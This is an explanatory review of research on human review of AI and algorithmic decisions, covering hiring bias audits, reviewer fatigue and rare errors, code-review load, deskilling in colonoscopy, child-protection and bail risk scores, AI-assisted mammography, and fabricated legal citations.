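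In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how bias can grow as it passes from people to an AI and back. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They had a slight tendency to answer "sad", and an AI trained on their answers had a much stronger one. New participants who interacted with this AI became more biased. Interacting with other people had a weaker effect.

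Like the hiring model described earlier, an AI can score higher by exaggerating a bias. If people label ambiguous faces "sad" 55% of the time, a model that always labels them "sad" matches people's labels more often than one that does so 55% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a social stereotype. The image generator Stable Diffusion overrepresented white men in its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people were more likely to think that a white man was a financial manager. Interacting with an accurate AI, however, improved people's judgements. Glickman and Sharot measured these changes in an experiment and did not follow actual hiring decisions.

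### Seeing one case or many

Even a careful recruiter can learn little from Julia's file alone. Suppose 200 men and 200 women, all equally qualified, apply for similar jobs, and a screening tool recommends 80 of the men and 56 of the women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Recommended | 80 | 56 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |
| Rejected | 120 | 144 |

If the tool had recommended women at the same rate as men, it would have recommended 80 women, so bias accounts for 24 of the women's rejections. Julia is one of the 144 women it rejected. Even a recruiter who knew the size of the bias could conclude only that there was a one-in-six chance that it caused her rejection. Overturning all 144 rejections would correct those 24 decisions but also let through 120 women whom the tool would have rejected without the bias.

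A larger batch doesn't help much. If 20 recruiters each see ten of the men and ten of the women, about 63% will see the tool recommend fewer women than men. With a fair tool that recommended 40% of both groups, about 41% would see the same thing by chance, so no recruiter could tell from one such batch which tool they had. But someone with all 400 results would have good evidence of bias, because a fair tool would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

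Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives 0.70. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe a common rule of thumb from American employment guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.80 as unacceptable, but they warn that it may not suit European law. Arbitrary review can also satisfy the rule. If recruiters overturned a fifth of all rejections at random, 52% of the men and 42% of the women would be selected, and the ratio would rise to 0.82 without anyone having identified a biased rejection.

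A gap in selection rates doesn't prove bias either, because real groups of applicants may differ in qualifications. Kaya and Bogers therefore compare the rates among qualified candidates. But someone has to decide who is qualified, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that overseers often have no agreed, unbiased outcome to check against. The provider of a hiring tool and the employer who uses it may even disagree about what is fair.

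Gaube and colleagues give the example of a system that scores job interviews and may disadvantage applicants whose first language isn't English. They assign its overseers both individual and group checks. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes, including the decisions people make with the AI's help. Testing the AI alone would miss any bias its reviewers add.

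Another approach is to show reviewers the AI's pattern of bias across many cases. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with simulated parole decisions. Participants decided on their own, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual explanation of its possible ethnic bias. The explanations made decisions fairer. They may help reviewers adjust for a known bias, but someone must first collect enough cases to discover it.

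### Recruiters who search as well as review

The most favourable evidence for human involvement comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters first see an AI's candidate recommendations, which they can check or skip, and then search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025.

The recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than the AI's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the recommendations before searching for more candidates. By this measure, people and AI together did better than either alone. The deciders in Italy and Germany showed no such advantage in performance.

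The recruiters could not have done this by looking for unfair treatment of women, because the portal hides names, photos and gender. Hiding these details also limited the recruiters' own bias. On average, the recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job and contacted 23 people, so they could add candidates the AI had missed, which a recruiter who only approves or rejects the tool's recommendations cannot do.

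Recruiters decided for each job whether to check the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the comparison was not randomised. The jobs where they used the AI may have had a different mix of candidates, which could explain some of the apparent benefit.

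## Fatigue, rare errors and loss of skill among reviewers

The experiments on wrong and biased advice were short, whereas reviewers at work may check outputs all day for years. People often use "fatigue" for four different problems that can result. Reviewers can get worse at detecting errors as a session goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement. Even fresh reviewers can miss errors because errors are rare. Reviewers can have more outputs or alarms than they have time to check. They can also lose a skill because they no longer practise it. A rest break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't make errors more common, shorten the queue or bring back a lost skill.

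### Attention over a session

Norman Mackworth did the founding experiment on vigilance after Britain's Royal Air Force found that radar operators were missing signals. In the experiment, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer jump forward once a second on a blank clock face and had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. In two-hour sessions, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

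In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a review of later research, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that monitoring is demanding work, although it may look merely boring. If they are right, watching over a mostly reliable system can wear people out even when they seem to be doing very little.

The decline may not carry over to checking documents. Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas a suspicious citation stays on the page.

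A large randomised trial in English breast screening tested whether readers get worse as they work through a batch of mammograms in ordinary practice. Two readers check each woman's mammogram, so if both tire while following the same order, the women at the end get two tired readers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the two readers use different orders for about half of the batches. Among nearly 1.2 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% with different orders and 0.87% with the same order. This is strong evidence that any decline makes little practical difference in that service. But a batch held only a few dozen women, and readers who can pause between batches are better off than someone who has to watch a screen for two hours.

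### Errors that seldom appear

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because they knew the second session was a test and may have been more careful. Still, this supports the earlier suspicion that experiments with many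 planted errors overstate catch rates in ordinary work.

Rarity could lower the catch rate by making reviewers worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones (a lower d′) or by making them less ready to object. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found the second effect in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. The earlier illustration of harmful review is therefore too pessimistic, because it assumed that false corrections stay at 4% as the catch rate falls. With d′ held at 2.0, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would change only about 1.2% of right outputs. Review would then raise the number of errors per 1,000 outputs from 10 to about 12, rather than to 26.

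All of these experiments involved searching pictures. A lawyer who looks up every citation depends much less on noticing errors, because the lookup either finds the case or doesn't. But if errors are rare, the lawyer could still miss one by deciding, after a hundred sound citations, that the next isn't worth looking up.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and unsafe doses. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 of these warnings and found that doctors overrode about 53%. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate.

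Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. A manager could not see this difference from the override rates alone.

High approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of its programming agent's permission requests, but this doesn't show inattention, since most of the requests may well be harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests. That is plausible, but testing it would require measuring how often users approve requests they should refuse, and whether that rate rises with the number of requests they have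 seen.

### More code than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of rising review volume. It covers 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in pull requests, within a year.

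| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's volume of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. Reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, but on more changes overall. For every 100 changes the company used to produce, it now produced 310. About 65 of these had a written human comment, up from 39, while about 99 had no human review, up from 11.

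The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Probably not all of them did, given how quickly the number grew, but the records can't show how long anyone looked.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted changes got a human review less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it had more to do with who was using AI than with how reviewers treated AI code. However, human comments per thousand lines declined. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit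 review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people.

In He and colleagues' data, changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the target was set, the AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Reviewers at this company apparently had too much code of every kind, rather than neglecting AI code in particular.

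### What flat merge and revert rates can prove

The share of changes that developers merged into the company's code drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim to rule out slower or hidden damage.

Even that modest conclusion depends almost entirely on the reverts. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who approve everything also produce a high one. Reverts are more informative, but they capture only errors that someone notices and decides to undo.

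The revert rate could stay flat while review gets worse. Suppose, for example, that 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. Careful reviewers stop 30 of them, and colleagues later find and revert five of the other 20. Hurried reviewers stop only 10. If colleagues are also reading less code, they may find and revert only five of the remaining 40. The revert rate is about 0.5% in both cases, but the number of undiscovered faults rises from 15 to 35.

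Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is somewhat reassuring. But this comparison doesn't cover repairs by other people or faults that take months to appear.

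A stronger test would have independent engineers closely examine random samples of changes merged before and after the rise in volume. They would count the faults that nobody had noticed, which merge and revert rates leave out.

### The hours a real check takes

Suppose a company sends customers 2,000 AI-drafted replies a day, and checking the facts in each one takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 200 hours a day, or 34 people each checking for six hours. If the company had only five reviewers working those hours, they would have 54 seconds per reply.

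The five reviewers can skim all 2,000 replies at 54 seconds each, or they can spend six minutes on each of 300 and let the other 1,700 go out unread. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 replies are wrong and a six-minute check catches 60% of errors. Checking a random 300 would then catch between three and four errors on average. Skimming would catch more if reviewers spotted over 9% of the errors, which they might well do. But hurried reviewers may also spoil some correct replies, and only the longer checks would give the company a decent estimate of how often its system is wrong. A policy that only requires a person to approve every reply permits 54-second checks as well as six-minute ones.

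If AI doubles the number of replies, review hours also double unless each check gets faster. Software that finds the relevant record for the reviewer could shorten each check. Pressure to clear the queue would also shorten it, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors.

### Whether AI makes the work less tiring

AI may reduce strain overall, even if checking its output is tiring, because it takes over some of the work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with a total of 2,885 health workers. Its pooled results cover only software that drafts clinical notes from consultation audio, because the other tools varied too much to combine.

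Clinicians who used the note-drafting software reported less effort. The pooled reduction was large, at 1.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.42 to 2.16), but it comes from only two studies. The estimate for mental demand was equally large but not statistically significant. In three studies with 502 clinicians, the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.86), or about 180 fewer cases per 1,000 clinicians.

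The benefit might not appear elsewhere. Bang also gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. The interval for the burnout odds ratio is 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could nearly vanish or become much more common. It is this wide partly because there were few studies. Most of the users had volunteered to try the software early, and many of the studies had no control group.

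Other tools sometimes added to the burden on staff. After a paediatric emergency department introduced AI alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, staff's average workload score rose from 43 to 57. In a German radiology department, AI for prostate scans did not reduce workload, and reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Each finding comes from a single study, and Bang rates the evidence on both kinds of tool as very uncertain.

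There is very little direct evidence about fatigue when people review text from language models. Clinicians had such text to check in the 21 note-drafting studies, but none of the studies used a validated measure of checking effort or over-trust in the AI. In another study, 162 physicians received GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages, and their average task-load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 over five weeks. The score may have fallen because the drafts were good or because the physicians checked them lightly, and a workload questionnaire can't show which. A direct test would plant errors in drafts and compare the number that reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

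### Skills that reviewers stop practising

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Operators are supposed to take over when a system fails, but the more it does by itself, the less practice they get. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents will reduce the practice of the people who oversee them in the same way. Theirs is a position paper that draws on research into other kinds of automation and AI use.

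Some of that older evidence comes from aviation. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely. The study compared different groups of pilots, so it doesn't show how any one pilot's skill changed over time.

The most discussed medical evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After introducing it, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more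 than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, and these clinics had several. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their caseload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier schedule could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Patients in the later period were also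 slightly younger, but the drop in detection remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Detection was also lower with the AI on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only part of the loss. But a busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

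A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
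| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after AI. The researchers planned this study in advance and collected more examinations than the Polish team, so it deserves at least as much weight. It isn't conclusive, because the results for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a drop of about 5 points, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

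The two results may be compatible, because the Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's markings may search less actively on days without them, but recover once the software is permanently removed. That would be a change of habit, which Osmani also suggests, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Neither study tested this explanation.

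Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest in a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors may practise the automated part of a task less because they put more effort into other parts, such as deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals let the underlying skill disappear. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two of his co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

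The letter recommends that hospitals schedule regular work without AI and record performance with and without it separately. An operator who keeps only the combined figures might not notice a decline in unaided skill until the software fails and can no longer compensate for it.

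## Field studies and incident records of human review

Reviewers at work often have information, colleagues and responsibilities that experiments leave out. But researchers can rarely plant errors in real decisions, because someone could get hurt. To study how people handle bad advice in the field, researchers usually have to wait for a software fault or compare decisions made before and after an agency adopts a tool.

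### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers called screeners decide which reports of child neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts the risk that each child in a report will be removed from home or reported again, scoring the two risks separately, and the screener sees the highest score. If any child's removal score is at least 18, the tool flags the report, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

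After the launch, a fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real entries, so screeners saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. They could then compare reports that had shown similar scores but should have had different ones. Screeners who simply followed the tool would have treated these reports alike.

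When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. They sent reports that should have been flagged to investigation at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' later decisions support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

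Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They closed 34% of all flagged reports without an investigation, and 43% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They could partly distinguish mistaken flags from correct ones, but they still sent 57% of the mistaken ones to investigation. Some of these may have deserved an investigation anyway, because the corrected score is only the tool's own estimate of risk. A follow-up paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias in the cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close.

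The screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports overall both before and after its launch, but the share they investigated among reports that met the criteria for a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners could depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones without noticing the fault, if they formed their own view of the case and gave the score only part of the weight. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, where the missing entries were still visible. Human review has this benefit only when the reviewer has another source of information about the case.

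### The dispute over racial disparity

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that screeners in Allegheny County reduced the racial disparity the tool would have produced alone. The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, partly because their data sometimes counted one child as several. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with the new data. The table shows the share of children whose reports were sent for investigation, leaving out cases where screeners had no choice.

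| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

"Tool alone" means investigating every child the tool rated as high risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children instead of about 47%, so the comparison reflects changes in both who decides and how many families are investigated. The main result seems to hold despite this. If the county had investigated only the children with a flag, about 27% of the Black and white children, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

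Another result reversed with the new data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the tool-alone comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to decide without people. They compare decisions before and after the launch, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Stapleton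 took the opposite view in an Associated Press story republished by the Pulitzer Center: "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

The two teams ask partly different questions. Stapleton and colleagues mainly ask how much the screeners improved on the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues ask how much using the tool helped the screeners. The screeners could have both made better decisions than the tool alone and benefited from using it.

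The two studies disagree about the change over time. In the table the gap shrank by only 0.7 points, and Fogliato and colleagues also found that the launch had no effect on disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues have the better design for this question because they cover more years and checked that the rates for Black and white children followed similar trends before the launch. But two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable. An agency considering removing its reviewers, however, should care more about the hypothetical 17.9-point gap than about either estimate of the change.

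### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool with 4,681 families in another American child protection agency. They randomly chose the families for whom social workers could see a score from 1 to 20. The agency's workers met in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate. The teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, and it came with no recommendation. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

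Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so the gain apparently came from better choices about which families to investigate. They also did not simply investigate more high-scoring families. Their written notes suggest that seeing the score led them to discuss information the algorithm lacked, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

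In the trial, differences in harm between children of different races, ethnicities, sexes and incomes roughly halved, although these changes were not statistically significant. The teams also investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, whom they had previously investigated at unusually high rates. This second result is tentative because only 4% of the children in the sample were Black.

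Grimon and Mills conclude that there was synergy, meaning that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The trial directly compared only people who had the algorithm's score with people who did not. Letting the algorithm decide alone was illegal and impractical, so they estimated how it would have done. The evidence for synergy is therefore weaker than the evidence that the tool helped the workers.

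### Judges and risk scores

Results from courts have been less encouraging. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges receive a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judges responded to the score but systematically departed from the recommendations that came with it. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

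In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with higher risk scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high scores. A judge may think that youth makes a person less blameworthy even though it makes reoffending more likely. Overriding a score for that reason is a mistake by the tool's standard but not by the judge's, and a count of overrides can't separate such decisions from errors.

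Stevenson's abstract for a lecture, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), reports racial disparities both in the risk score and in how judges applied it.

A tool for bail decisions in Kentucky may have widened racial differences because of how judges used it. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of a 2019 paper by the economist Alex Albright, the racial gap in detention grew after the tool was introduced, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants benefited more from lenient ones. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. This second pattern is selective adherence, which the simulated hiring and lending experiments mostly did not find.

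In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, using the fact that judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges get less of the blame for a crime committed by someone they released if the tool recommended the release. This differs from automation bias as psychologists usually describe it, because the recommendation may not increase the judge's faith in the tool's accuracy. If so, training judges to doubt the tool would have little effect.

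In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of these judges did no better than overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An agency that looked only at its average reviewer would miss this difference, and a blanket ban on overrides would also prevent the good ones.

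### Breast screening shared with AI

The largest field studies of people working with AI come from breast screening. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

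Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round or within two years. Screening may have missed it, or it may have grown since.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
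| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the result meets the trial's own standard of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, and Lund University reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

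This is strong evidence for the new way of organising the work, but it doesn't measure how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. The benefit could have come from the marks, from assigning two readers to the riskiest scans, or from both. The programme could improve even if radiologists corrected none of the AI's errors.

Germany's PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women for more tests. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and some preferred it for scans it had already tagged as normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but the study is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of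 the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

One feature uses the AI to check the radiologist's reading. The radiologist reads the scan first, and an alert appears only if they call it normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. It will take a few years of follow-up with the women to determine how many of those rejections were right.

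The "normal" tag is closer to ordinary human review, because the radiologist can see the AI's verdict and overrule it. The software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still called back 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer, or about 95 callbacks per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if no one had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and callbacks would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5%.

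This fits the earlier algebra about rare errors. Calling back 95 women to find one cancer may still be worthwhile, depending on how one weighs the harms. The 20 catches are also not enough to calculate a catch rate, because radiologists may have missed other cancers among the tagged scans. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each tagged scan, compared with 30 seconds on scans for which the AI gave no verdict.

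### Invented citations in court

Incident records collect outputs that got past everyone who was supposed to check them. The largest such record on fabrication is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. It covers false citations and other kinds of made-up argument, and includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor.

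The person who files a document is responsible for checking it, and some courts now say so explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule change requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. But many filers aren't lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), analysed the database and found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. Those cases provide little evidence about professional review, because no professional checked the filings.

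The database also lacks a denominator. Let U be the number of legal documents that people draft with AI, e the share that contain a fabrication, c the share of those that someone corrects before filing, and d the chance that an uncorrected one ends up in a decision that Charlotin finds. The number of recorded cases is then

U × e × (1 − c) × d.

The database could hold the same number of cases whether review is careful or poor. Suppose people draft a million documents and 5% contain a fabrication. If reviewers correct 90% of these 50,000 documents and courts expose 40% of the rest, the database will hold 2,000 cases. It will also hold 2,000 if reviewers correct only half and courts expose 8% of the rest.

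Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. The count can rise because more people use AI or because judges have started looking up citations, and fall because lawyers have become more careful or because judges have stopped writing about a familiar problem. Measuring the fabrication rate requires testing a sample of outputs. UNC Law Library cites such a test by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools fabricated in 17% to 33% of cases even though they retrieve documents before answering. Measuring how often reviewers catch fabrications would require a law firm to save its AI drafts and have someone independently check both the drafts and the final filings.

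Incident records are good evidence that a failure can happen, and they sometimes show how it happens. *Flycatcher*, for example, shows that repeated AI review can fail as a substitute for looking something up, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Government failures with a person in the process

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report, a review of an automated system for penalising welfare recipients, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University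 of Sydney, found the errors after noticing a book he had never heard of under a colleague's name. He caught them because he knew the field, but anyone could have discovered that the works did not exist by searching a library catalogue.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for closer examination, and the model raised the scores of claimants who did not have Dutch nationality. An official was supposed to review each high-risk claim by hand, but Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that these officials received no information about why the model had given a claim a high score. The Dutch data protection authority separately found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

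The officials therefore lacked the information that the EDPS considers necessary for effective oversight. As with Julia's rejection, a reviewer could not detect the bias from one family's paperwork. The case is good evidence that systematic discrimination can occur even when human review is required. It does not show how often officials caught individual errors, because the inquiries examined how the system worked and did not test its reviewers.

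### Why some reviewers do better

Human review does not always work better in the field than in the laboratory. Allegheny's screeners closed 43% of the reports that the tool had flagged by mistake, while the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues chose the right category in 45.5% of readings with wrong suggestions. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these figures are no evidence that real stakes make people immune to bad advice. Field review succeeded most clearly with scores that were too low, where screeners could see reasons for concern that the score had missed.

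Outside information is the best-supported explanation for that success. Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score discussed more of the information the algorithm lacked, and that the gains came mainly from complex cases. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who overrode well were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm didn't have. Neither study randomly gave some reviewers more information than others, so the evidence is only suggestive. Outside information is also not enough by itself, since most of the bail judges had information the algorithm didn't and their overrides still made the results worse.

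The effects of local knowledge and experience remain mostly untested. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the county's records before the score was introduced. Screeners who start with the tool might rely on it more, which would fit concerns about lost skills, but the study did not compare the two groups. The screeners also saw no explanation of the score. An explanation might have exposed the fault or discouraged them from opening the records.

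More time is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it by giving some reviewers longer than others. It probably can't explain the child protection results, because workers have only minutes to decide which families to investigate, according to Grimon and Mills.

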